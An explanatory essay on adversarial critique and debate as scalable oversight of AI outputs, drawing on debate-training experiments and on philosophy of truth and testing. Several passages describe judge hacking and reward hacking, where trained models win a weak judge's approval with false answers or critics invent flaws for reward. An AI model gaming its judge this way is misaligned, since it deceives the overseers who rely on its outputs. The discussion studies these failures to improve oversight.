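# Can surviving adversarial critique show that a model's output is true?

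## What it means for a model's output to survive criticism

In adversarial critique, a critic, either a person or another model, looks for errors in an AI model's output, and a judge decides whether any of the objections stands. Researchers like the method because language models now produce work that few people can check in full, such as long mathematical proofs and large pieces of software. Someone who cannot certify the whole work may still be able to rule on one alleged mistake in it. Developers use the method to check single answers, to choose among many answers and to train models. They disagree about how much it shows when an output survives, and philosophers argued about what criticism can establish long before AI models existed.

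### A false step in a minimum problem

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from experiments at Google DeepMind. A model receives a competition problem about three positive numbers x, y and z, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z. Given that E + F = 8, the model has to find the smallest possible value of E × F.

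Since F = 8 − E, the product equals E(8 − E), which shrinks as E moves away from 4 in either direction, so the problem is to find how far from 4 E can get. The model sets a = x/y, b = y/z and c = z/x. Since abc = 1, these are the three roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0. A cubic with three real roots has a derivative with real roots, which here requires E² + 3E − 24 ≥ 0, so E must be at least (√105 − 3)/2, or about 3.62. The model assumes that E can reach this bound, substitutes it into E(8 − E), and answers (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86.

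The assumption is the false step. A cubic with three real roots must have a derivative with real roots, but the converse does not hold. The critic, limited to 100 words, objects that when E equals the bound, the cubic has only one real root, so no numbers a, b and c give that value of E. The judge, a smaller model, checks the objection. At the bound, the cubic could have three real roots only if they were all equal. Since the roots must be positive and have a product of 1, each would be 1, and their sum would be 3, not 3.62. The judge rules for the critic. The ruling is correct, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, although the judge never found that number.

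### The parts of the test

The *proposer* is the model that produced the solution, the *critic* looks for errors and states objections, and the *judge* decides whether an objection stands. In the DeepMind experiments, a single model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, while a weaker model judges. The proposer sees only the problem, reasons in a private section, and then writes a visible solution. The critic sees the problem and the visible solution but not the private reasoning, and the judge sees the problem, the solution and the critique. None of the three has a calculator, a search engine or the means to run code.

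Under the instructions, the judge must disregard persuasive language and rule only on whether the proposer's original final answer is correct. A solution can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so a sound objection to the reasoning doesn't necessarily show that the answer is wrong. In the minimum problem, the flaw did make the answer wrong, because a value that no permitted numbers produce cannot be the minimum. So before asking what survival shows, we need to know whether the judge was ruling on the answer or on the argument for it.

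Every such test also has a *budget*, meaning the words, rounds, time and money it allows. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critique, and in one variant they let the proposer reply. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a far larger budget, which entered a challenge of ten research problems in mathematics. An author model drafts a proof, a critic model reports gaps, and the author revises, until the critic accepts the proof or the system runs out of rounds, money or time. The challenge allowed 24 hours, and the model calls cost about $350 per problem. The critic keeps its memory of earlier drafts for three rounds and then starts afresh, and a proof passes only if a critic that has not seen the earlier exchanges approves it. The system has no separate judge, so the critic decides whether a proof passes.

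A *verdict* need not be yes or no. The DeepMind judge votes eight times on each case, independently, so an answer can win by six votes to two. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, allow an objection to be upheld, rejected or unresolved, and their protocol discards the unresolved cases. They also require the critic to supply a *witness of error*, a specific demonstration that the judge can check against a short excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a test that a program fails. Similarly, the instructions for a model that audits proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) ask for a "local, checkable rejection certificate" and state that suspicion is not enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that a judge should verify the critic's position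 rather than summarise it as testimony.

In this report, an output *survives* criticism if the judge upholds no objection against it, given a stated critic, judge and budget. The definition includes these conditions because changing them could change the result. A better critic might find a flaw that this one missed, and the same critic might have explained in 500 words an objection it could not explain in 50.

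### Four outcomes

Whether an output survives criticism is a separate question from whether it is true. Checking its truth requires *ground truth*, a correct answer that someone has established independently of the critic and the judge. Competition problems come with reference answers, but research problems don't, so expert referees have to judge correctness instead.

All four combinations occur in practice. Another of the DeepMind cases asks for the values of x for which three given logarithms form a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly answers 64 and 1/4, the critic wrongly claims that the solution treats a first term of zero inconsistently, and the judge checks the algebra and dismisses the objection. In the mathematics challenge, Schmitt and colleagues report two mistakes by critics. On the eighth problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical assertion the cited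 references did not support, and the human referees rejected it. On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the referees found it correct up to minor revisions.

| | The judge upholds no objection | The judge upholds an objection |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is true** | True and surviving: the logarithm problem (Kenton and colleagues) | True and rejected, a *false rejection*: the third challenge problem (Schmitt and colleagues) |
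| **The output is false** | False and surviving, a *false survival*: the eighth challenge problem (Schmitt and colleagues) | False and rejected: the minimum problem (Kenton and colleagues) |

Someone who learns that an output survived criticism still has to infer whether it is true. The reliability of that inference depends on how often true outputs survive and how often false ones do. These rates can be measured only where ground truth is available, and in those cases the test isn't needed.

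Some protocols don't fit neatly into one row. Marro and colleagues let a critic win by showing that an answer is too obscure to check within the budget, because a crucial step has no justification or a symbol is undefined. This rule is reasonable for an examination, but it means a true answer can fail because it is poorly explained, so survival under it measures legibility as well as truth.

### Definition, criterion and training signal

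A definition of truth states what it is for a claim to be true, while a *criterion of truth* is a usable test for telling whether a claim is true. For example, to be gold is to be the element with atomic number 79. A jeweller who puts a drop of nitric acid on a ring to see whether the metal dissolves is applying a criterion. It is a decent one, but platinum also passes. A training signal is a third thing, the number that a training procedure pushes upward. If a dealer pays a workshop for every piece that resists the acid, the workshop has a reason to look for cheap metals that resist it, so the test may be less reliable on new rings than it was on old ones.

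Survival can play any of these roles, and they are easy to confuse. Marro and colleagues deem an answer correct if no adversary has convincingly proved otherwise. Although this has the form of a definition, they do not mean it as an account of truth, since they also state that an answer with no witness against it has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong, and that future critics may refute an answer that survives today's. They offer a working substitute for cases where nobody can supply an answer key. In the minimum problem, by contrast, 22√11 − 57 was the correct answer before any criticism took place.

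Their protocol also shows that the criterion is asymmetric. If the judge never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld objection proves that the output is wrong, but the absence of one does not prove that it is right. Marro and colleagues require their judges to be sound in this way. A language model or a tired human can only approximate this soundness, so in practice both columns of the table contain mistakes.

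### One verdict, three uses

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a fatal error. This critic could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist.

The simplest use is to check one proof, and their system treats a proof as finished once 64 separate attempts to find a flaw in it have failed. The scores can also be used to filter candidates. For a hard problem, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs, obtains 64 reviews of each, and has the model rewrite the highest-scoring ones to address the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds. Finally, the scores are used as a reward in training the proof-writing model. The proof's score makes up 76 per cent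 of the main reward, and the quality of the model's assessment of its own proof makes up the rest. Checking and filtering need no special training, and *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that uses none, accepting a solution only if it robustly passes review.

A check leaves the output unchanged, a filter changes which output reaches the user, and a reward changes the model that writes the outputs. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects or trains outputs to score well with the judge. The experiments repeatedly use three techniques to apply it.

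In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on human preferences. People typically compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then does the scoring. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model supplies the judgements. If six of the eight votes in the DeepMind set-up favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The procedure doesn't check outputs against ground truth. If the judge makes systematic errors, the procedure rewards outputs that benefit from them just as it rewards correct ones, and a model that learns to win approval this way is *judge hacking*. In one run without a critic, the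 judge accepted 128 as the answer to a counting problem whose answer is 704.

Best-of-n selection samples n outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on early experiments at New York University and Anthropic, describes sampling several arguments and keeping the one that most swayed an AI judge. The procedure is easy to run and can select strongly for outputs that pass the judge. Suppose the model is always wrong on a problem, and the judge passes 5 per cent of false answers. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. When some of the 64 answers are true, the same selection can help a great deal, because a competent judge then has a true answer to find.

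A *debate* is a contest in which models argue against each other before a judge, whether to check answers or to train the models. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, where a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. In self-play, a model trains against itself, as chess and Go programs have done, so its opponent improves as it does. Kenton and colleagues use self-play to train the proposer and critic together. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so one gains only what the other loses. To find out which moves help, the procedure picks a turn at random, holds everything before it fixed, samples several versions of that turn and plays each one through to a verdict. Self-play rewards the critic for a ruling against the proposer even when the proposer is right, so the critic is also under optimisation pressure.

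### The question and four answers to it

To know what survival shows, we therefore need to know how many times more often true outputs survive than false ones, in two separate cases. In the first, nobody has optimised the output against the test. An example is a single solution from a model that has never trained on this judge's verdicts. In the second, the model has been trained to survive. A ratio measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training changes which false outputs the model produces and may favour those whose flaws the critic misses or the judge excuses.

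There are four competing views on these questions. Some philosophers define truth as what would survive all possible criticism, so survival guarantees truth only at that ideal limit. Others treat survival as evidence, which is stronger the more likely the test was to expose an error if there was one. Shao and colleagues rely on something like this when they treat a proof as more likely to be valid the more checking has failed to find a fault in it. Theorists of debate argue that under the right rules telling the truth is the winning strategy, so training a model to win also trains it to be right. Sceptics expect that training against a critic will instead select for whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

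## The view that truth is what would survive all criticism

Philosophers who define truth through criticism can accept that the minimum problem had a correct answer before any critic looked at it. They define a true answer as one that would survive if criticism went on without limit, whether or not anyone ever criticises it, so surviving an actual attack doesn't make an answer true.

The view is appealing because it is hard to say what it would mean for a theory to be false if nothing could ever count against it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a theory that fits all the evidence anyone could gather and meets every standard by which we judge theories. He called the position that such a theory might still be false "metaphysical realism", and found it unintelligible. In *Response to Commentators*, the philosopher Crispin Wright (1996) makes a similar point about ethics. He asks how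 someone who identified moral truth with whatever "survives the most careful and well-informed disputation" would be worse at moral argument than anyone else. If they would be no worse, it is unclear what mistake they have made.

### Four definitions

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Peirce argues that our whole conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. He says the only effect of real things is to cause belief, so he explains reality by asking which beliefs are true. His example is measuring the speed of light. One investigator times the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another observes the transits of Venus, and others use the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each investigator improves the method. Peirce defines the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate",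 and the real as what that opinion represents.

"All criticism" here means investigation with no time limit, and not only by human beings. Peirce allows that our perversity might keep an arbitrary proposition universally accepted until our species died out. That would not make it true, because another species with the ability and the will to investigate would eventually reach the true opinion. Copies of the essay differ on how firmly he expected convergence. He calls it a "great hope" in one copy and a "great law" in the version that Wright (2000) quotes in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*. Wright doubts that Peirce clearly held the view now named after him, which concerns what investigators *would* agree on at an ideal limit that they may never reach.

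In a 1973 essay on theories of truth, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a statement is true if everyone who could join the discussion would agree to it, persuaded only by the better argument. According to the lecture slides *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, all potential participants must have an equal chance to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications. Habermas also required that they be able to speak sincerely and that nobody be able to give orders that others have no equal chance to refuse. "All criticism" therefore means every objection that any competent speaker could raise in a discussion where neither rank nor fear keeps anyone silent.

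Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". On this view, a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out. Like a frictionless surface, these conditions can't be reached, and Putnam thought we can't even be certain of having come close enough. In 1990 he explained that he had never meant one set of conditions ideal for every question. For example, the ideal way to find out whether there is a chair in his study is to look while in the study, in good light, with good eyesight and a clear head. "All criticism" then means whatever could go wrong in judging that particular statement.

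Wright's own version, from *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), calls a statement *superassertible* if some state of information warrants it and every improvement on that state would warrant it too. This definition needs no ideal endpoint. Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability* quotes it as requiring that some warrant "survive arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree" as well as any amount of new information. Market making, a proposal for training AI models, similarly aims for a belief that no further argument would shift.

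Philip Pettit objected that no run of tosses could make it superassertible that a coin is fair, since a freak run of heads might always follow. Wright replied that "every improvement" covers only the improvements a suitable investigator would find in the world as it actually is, so the mere possibility of a freak run is irrelevant. The claim that the coin is fair fails to be superassertible only if a longer series of tosses really would overturn it.

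Superassertibility also requires more than surviving AI researchers' tests. A superassertible statement needs a positive warrant that lasts, but an output can survive those tests even when nobody has a good reason to believe it.

### What the critic is allowed to know

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer built a theory of knowledge around a contest between a claimant and a critic. The contest is meant to show when a person is justified, not to define truth. In *Theory of Knowledge*, Lehrer (1990) makes truth a separate condition of knowledge and holds that it is true that p if and only if p.

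*Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 6* (Mattey, 2002) sets out the rules. An objection is any statement that would make the claim less reasonable to accept if the claimant accepted the statement than if he rejected it. The claimant answers an objection by showing, from other things he accepts, that the claim is more reasonable than the objection. Suppose a visitor to Edinburgh Zoo claims to see a zebra, and the critic suggests that it is a mule with painted stripes. The visitor replies that he has no reason to think the zoo would paint a mule. He doesn't have to prove that the animal isn't one. If he can deal with every objection in a similar way, he is personally justified.

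A claimant who wins Lehrer's game against a critic may still be wrong. He answers from his own beliefs, so he could win every round with beliefs that fit together well but have little to do with the world. Lehrer's reply, which Mattey (2002) describes in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, is a second game in which an "ultracritic" may also order the claimant to give up anything false. Suppose a teacher believes that her student Mr Nogot owns a Ferrari, because he drives one and has shown her the papers, and she concludes that someone in her class owns a Ferrari. Nogot doesn't own one, but another student, Mr Havit, does, though she has no evidence of it. Her conclusion is true, and she wins the ordinary game. She loses the ultra game because the critic tells her to drop her belief about Nogot. If she also had good evidence about a third student who did own a Ferrari,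 she would win the ultra game despite her error, because her justification wouldn't depend on it.

The teacher and her claim are the same in both games, and only the critic's knowledge differs. Winning against an ultracritic is connected to truth because the ultracritic already knows which of the teacher's beliefs are false. The ultra game therefore can't define truth, since its rules already rely on that notion. It also can't serve as a practical test because, as Mattey remarks, nobody can play against an omniscient critic. A real critic may share the claimant's errors. In the DeepMind experiments, one model is both proposer and critic, so some shared errors seem likely.

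### When nobody makes the objection

Correcting a claimant can mean adding missing facts as well as striking out errors. In another example from Lehrer, a witness sees Tom Grabit take a book from the library. The same day, Tom's father says that Tom's identical twin, John, is in town. The father's statement seems to undermine the witness's claim, but he has a mental condition and has imagined the twin. Once someone adds this fact, the witness's claim stands again.

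In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave a general account of such cases. An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. Call the witness's argument A, the argument from the father's remark B, and the argument that he imagined the twin C. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Under Dung's most cautious method, we first accept every argument that has no attacker, here only C. We then repeatedly add any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments we have already accepted. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so we add A and end with A and C. If two arguments attack only each other, we accept neither under this method, while a bolder method of Dung's lets us accept either one, but not both.

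In another version of the story, John exists and took the book, but nobody has heard of him. The framework then contains only A, which has no attacker, so we accept A at the first step even though it is false. The method uses only the pattern of attacks, which doesn't include objections nobody has made. The eighth proof in the mathematics challenge was in this position until the human referees objected to it. Acceptance could coincide with truth only if the framework contained every argument that could be made, including those based on undiscovered facts. This is also why the four definitions need the word "all".

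### Facts that no inquiry would recover

Even all possible criticism may not be enough to settle what is true, because evidence disappears. Terence Horgan's example is the population of Tennessee in 5000 BC. Presumably a definite number of people were there on a given day, but no one counted them, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out the number now.

Peirce foresaw the objection and mentions the lost books of the ancients. He answers that we can't know what an investigation lasting a million or a billion years would fail to find. A few years earlier, he says, nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of. This is a fair warning against calling a question unanswerable, but it gives no reason to think that every trace survives. Astronomers could learn what the stars were made of because starlight was still arriving, but the traces of a prehistoric population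 may be gone.

Wright replies that such counterexamples beg the question, because calling a statement true when no lasting warrant for it is available already assumes a notion of truth that does not depend on evidence. Hoffmann answers that we can readily conceive of such truths, for instance about the matter inside a black hole, and that this is at least some evidence that they are possible. I think Wright's logic is right, but requiring evidence for truth has a serious drawback. If no evidence bears on whether the population was odd or even, we lose our grounds for saying that it was one or the other. Wright calls statements about the past one of the "most fraught areas" for this kind of theory, and he never claimed that truth is superassertibility in every subject.

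### A truth that nobody could know

In 1963, Frederic Fitch published a logical argument against the view, crediting an anonymous referee whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. The argument doesn't depend on lost evidence. Suppose a cook boils a pot of rice and nobody ever counts the grains. Let q be the true statement of how many there are.

1. Assume that every truth is knowable: if a statement is true, someone could know it.
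2. Assume also that q is true and nobody ever knows it. Then the combined statement "q, and nobody ever knows that q" is true.
3. By step 1, someone could know the combined statement.
4. That person would know both halves, and so would know q.
5. People can know only what is true. The second half would therefore be true as well, and nobody would ever know q.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody could know the combined statement. If step 1 holds, the combined statement can't be true, for q or for anything else.
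7. By classical logic, it follows that for every truth, someone knows it at some time.

One argument starts from the assumption that every truth could be known and reaches the absurd conclusion that each truth is actually known by somebody at some time. Timothy Williamson used a version of this argument against superassertibility, replacing knowledge with warrant. Wright (1994) gives several replies in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*.

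One is that a warrant can be available without anyone having it, just as anyone could have counted the rice. No member of the group covered by "nobody" could have a warrant for both halves of the combined statement, but an outsider could. But if "nobody" covers everyone who ever actually lives, the outsider must be a merely possible person, and it is puzzling how such a person could have evidence about our particular pot of rice.

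Another reply is to reject step 7. In intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, "if q is true, someone knows it" doesn't follow from "q is not both true and unknown". But step 6 is already a problem, because if nobody ever knows that the pot held 8,000 grains, it follows even in intuitionistic logic that it didn't hold 8,000, and the same goes for every other number.

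Wright's best reply is to limit the claim. He proposes superassertibility only for subjects in which all truths are knowable, and "nobody will ever have a warrant for this" is not a moral or mathematical statement, even when "this" refers to one. The view might then be right about humor or morality, but it would no longer be a general account of truth.

### When checking changes the facts

Suppose that Putnam's study is empty. Putnam says that a very good way to find out what is in the study is to stand in it and look, but anyone who did so would make it no longer empty. A camera would solve this case but not others, such as the statement that ideal conditions for inquiry will never exist. That statement is probably true. On the Peircean definition, however, it is true only if investigators working under ideal conditions would believe it, and they would reject it because they would see that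 their conditions were ideal.

Alvin Plantinga found a stranger consequence, which Wright presents in simplified form. If conditions were ideal, it would be true that they were ideal, so by the definition the investigators would believe it. But the definition also implies that whatever they would believe under ideal conditions is true now, so conditions must already be ideal. This conclusion is clearly wrong, and Wright attributes the error to the form of the definition. It equates how things are with what people would believe in a different situation, but changing the situation can change the fact in question.

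He repairs it by comparing truth and belief within that same situation. If people were to judge a statement under good enough conditions, it *would then* be true if and only if they would believe it. This handles the empty study, because a person standing in it would believe it was occupied and would be right. It also handles Fitch's example, because anyone in a position to judge the combined statement would either learn q, which makes the second half false, or find that q is false. Either way, the statement would be false and they would not believe it. The principle must specify the good conditions, because defining them as "whatever it takes to be right" would make it empty.

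The repair works, but Wright acknowledges that it is no longer an analysis of truth. It describes how belief and truth would match where good checking takes place, and leaves open what makes a statement true where there is no such checking. Even the match may be imperfect, because many test procedures are not "sure fire" under ideal conditions, as Edwards (1996) points out in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*. Wright, answering a similar point from Williamson, allows that the principle may have to be limited to the claim that judgement and fact would *usually* agree.

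### Why Putnam and Habermas gave it up

*Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) dates Putnam's change of mind to a conference at St Andrews in 1990, based on his autobiography. Wright quotes the reasons Putnam gave in lectures published in 1994. One example is the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe." Borden was acquitted of murdering her father and stepmother in 1892. The sentence may be true even if nobody can ever establish it, and if it is true, that is simply because she did it. Putnam had come to think that we understand such a sentence because we can conceive of events that we can't verify, and that there is nothing mysterious about this.

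Wright thinks that Putnam conceded more than he needed to. Someone in the house that morning could have seen what happened, so the fact is beyond our reach only because we live at the wrong time. This is a good defence of the repaired principle, but it extends "all criticism" to witnesses whom no one can question now or in the future.

Habermas withdrew his definition in *Truth and Justification* (1999). A true statement can't stop being true, but a new argument can defeat a justification, however good the discussion that produced it. The participants could also never know that no new argument was coming. He now held that people in an ideal discussion would agree on a statement because it is true, and that their agreement is not what makes it true. He kept the older account for moral rightness because he thought there were no independent moral facts for a moral judgement to match.

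### From an unlimited inquiry to a finite test

Suppose these objections fail and one of the definitions is right, so that truth means surviving every possible criticism. The definition fits best for a mathematical proof written out in full, since a patient enough critic would eventually reach any false step. But a real test shows only that an output survived some criticisms. DeepSeek's system, for example, stops after 64 failed attempts to find a flaw, and the definition doesn't rule out that a 65th would find one.

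A claim can pass a very large number of checks and still be false. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A critic who tried every limit up to 900 million would find no counterexample. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. On Peirce's definition, the conjecture was false all along, because inquiry carried far enough refutes it. But in 1919 that definition could not have told anyone how strongly a few million successful checks supported the conjecture.

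Rejection isn't final either, unless the objection is sound. The argument against the witness in the library looked good until someone learned about the father's condition. Putnam's remark that we can't be certain of coming close enough to ideal conditions applies to both acceptance and rejection. A critic who runs out of time can't tell from the definition how much criticism is left or which verdicts it would reverse. To draw a conclusion about truth from a finite test, we need to know how likely this critic was to expose an error if there was one, which is close to what Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo require of a scientific test.

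## The view that survival is evidence, as strong as the test was severe

A test that ends after a limited number of objections can still give someone a good reason to believe the output.

### Mill's standing invitation

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that fallible people can have no better assurance of an opinion's truth than its survival of open criticism. Feeling certain doesn't protect anyone from error. The only safeguard for our best-founded beliefs, he wrote, is "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody accepts the invitation, or if those who accept it fail, we are still not certain, but we have done all we can. Mill held that we are justified in acting on an opinion if we presume it true because it has withstood every attempt to refute it, but not if we assume it true in order to forbid the attempts. Even Newton's physics, he added,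 would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

Later in 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet to explain the difference, and in 1915 Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity. By the time of Le Verrier's report, Newton's theory had survived more than 170 years of expert criticism, yet it was false, although it was an excellent approximation. Mill could accept this because he held that open criticism justified people's confidence in Newton, not that it proved Newton right.

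Mill also argued that someone who hears the objections to his opinion only from his own teachers doesn't hear them at full strength, and needs to hear them from people who believe them. A language model that objects because it was instructed to is closer to the teacher than to someone who believes the objection.

### Popper's corroboration

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory is *corroborated* when it survives attempts to refute it. It is corroborated more strongly by a severe test, one whose predicted result would be unlikely if the theory were false. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could easily have found half that bending or none. Popper contrasted this with psychological theories whose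 supporters could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. No behaviour could count against such a theory, so behaviour that fits it does not corroborate it.

Popper denied that corroboration makes a theory probable. A universal law covers an unlimited number of cases, and scientists can check only a finite number, so he put the probability of any such law at zero. He also pointed out that the more a theory implies, the less probable it is. "It will rain this week" is more probable than "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon", but the second is more useful and easier to test. If scientists wanted high probability above all, they would prefer theories that imply almost nothing. Popper therefore treated corroboration only as a report on a theory's past performance, not as evidence of how it will perform in future.

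The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that Popper's view gives an engineer no reason to prefer a well-tested theory to an untested one when building a bridge. Popper replied that choosing the best-tested theory is rational even though nothing guarantees success. But it is hard to see why that choice is rational if past tests have no bearing on the next bridge.

The difficulty is smaller for a model's output. Someone deciding whether to rely on a surviving answer to a competition problem needs to know what share of similar surviving answers are true, not the probability of a universal law. A researcher with ground truth for a sample can count how many of its surviving answers are true, and neither of Popper's arguments rules this out.

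### Mayo's severity requirement

Popper asked for sincere attempts at refutation, but the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo complains in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) that he never made this requirement precise. Sincerity isn't enough, since a sincere critic may be incompetent. Mayo (2024) instead holds that we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". That probability is the test's *severity*. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she uses the label "bad evidence, no test" for cases where a claim passes a test that probably wouldn't have found its flaws.

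If a critic approves 95 per cent of false proofs, the critic's approval is almost no evidence that a proof is correct, even if the critic writes three pages on each one. The critic must also object only to flawed proofs, which rules out one who catches every flaw by objecting to everything.

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, separates the goal of well-tested claims from the goal of highly probable ones. Her critics, including Peter Achinstein, have challenged her on this with the example of Isaac, a student who passes a test of college readiness. Suppose that every ready student passes and only 5 per cent of unready students do. If Isaac comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready, about 50 unready students pass for every ready one. Only about 2 per cent of the town's students who pass are ready, even though Isaac's pass seems to be good evidence that he is.

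Mayo thinks it is a fallacy to count the town's poor record against Isaac, who has passed a test that unready students usually fail. Yet a college that admitted everyone from the town who passed would be full of unready students. People who rely on many surviving outputs are in the college's position, so they need to know how often the model is right before its outputs are critiqued. If that rate is unknown, a researcher may still be able to measure the severity of the test, and in that case Mayo's approach is more practical.

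### Deriving the likelihood ratio

Let π be the share of outputs that are true before any criticism. Let *t* be the share of true outputs that survive and *f* the share of false outputs that survive. Out of N outputs, Nπ are true, and Nπ*t* of these survive. The other N(1 − π) are false, and N(1 − π)*f* of these survive. Dividing the first group of survivors by the second gives

true survivors / false survivors = π/(1 − π) × *t*/*f*.

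The first factor is the odds, before the test, that an output is true. The second, *t*/*f*, is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, survival is not evidence either way, because true and false outputs survive equally often.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are true. A critic and judge let through 90 per cent of the true outputs and 20 per cent of the false ones. Then 360 true outputs and 120 false ones survive, so 75 per cent of the survivors are true. The formula gives the same result, since odds of 2 to 3 multiplied by a ratio of 4.5 come to 3 to 1. Rejection is more informative in this example, since only 40 of the 520 rejected outputs, or about 8 per cent, are true.

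Outputs that survive the same test are much less likely to be true on harder problems. If only 5 per cent of the outputs are true, 45 true ones and 190 false ones survive, so a survivor has a 19 per cent chance of being true. A developer who measures the critic on easy problems and quotes the 75 per cent for hard ones would greatly overstate that chance, even if the critic performed equally well on both.

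Mayo (2025) objects to using likelihood ratios as statistical tests because a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks favourable can report the same ratio as one who fixed the sample size in advance, although the first is much more likely to mislead. Here *t* and *f* describe how the whole procedure performs, so they already include its chances of error. Her objection does apply if someone measures *f* on first attempts and then uses it for an output that survived on the tenth. The 75 per cent figure also no longer holds once developers select outputs that survive or train the model to produce them, because this can raise *f*.

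### A second critic

Suppose a second critic with the same rates also reviews every output, and an output survives only if it gets past both. If the critics make their mistakes independently, 81 per cent of true outputs and 4 per cent of false ones survive. That leaves 324 true outputs and 24 false ones, so 93 per cent of survivors are true. If the second critic instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the same 480 outputs survive and the figure stays at 75 per cent.

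Real critics fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share of false outputs that both critics would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the share added by the correlation between their errors. If each critic misses 20 per cent of false outputs and the correlation is 0.3, both miss 8.8 per cent rather than 4 per cent. If the correlation between their false rejections is also 0.3, 86 per cent of the outputs that survive both critics are true.

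Adding critics may not solve the problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2025) models people and language models that check one another's statements, and derives how many independent agents would keep the share of falsehoods at or below 5 per cent. That number is useful only if the agents are independent. Suppose a share *b* of false outputs contains errors that no available critic can find. These outputs always survive, so *f*, the share of false outputs that survive, can't fall below *b*. Since *t*, the share of true outputs that survive, can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio *t*/*f* can't exceed 1/*b*, however many critics we add.

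The table shows the share of surviving outputs that are true when 40 per cent of outputs were true at the start. Each critic on its own still passes 90 per cent of true outputs and 20 per cent of false ones. In the middle column, *b* is 10 per cent, and the critics are independent both in which of the remaining errors they miss and in which true outputs they wrongly reject.

| Number of critics | All mistakes independent | One false output in ten is beyond every critic | All mistakes identical |
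|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 70% | 75% |

In the middle column, ten critics do worse than one, because each extra critic wrongly rejects a tenth of the remaining true outputs while the undetectable false ones all stay in. After ten critics, only 35 per cent of the true outputs are left. A judge who never upheld a bad objection would prevent this, and the share of survivors that are true would then rise towards 87 per cent, the limit for a ratio of 10. Checking the objections therefore becomes more important as the number of critics grows.

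### How far language models make the same mistakes

Mill observed that people who distrust their own judgement often rely on "the world" instead, and that for each of them the world means the people they happen to meet, such as their party, sect or church. He added that the same causes that made someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Agreement among a thousand Londoners might therefore be little stronger as evidence than one opinion. Agreement among language models may have the same weakness, because they learn from overlapping collections of text.

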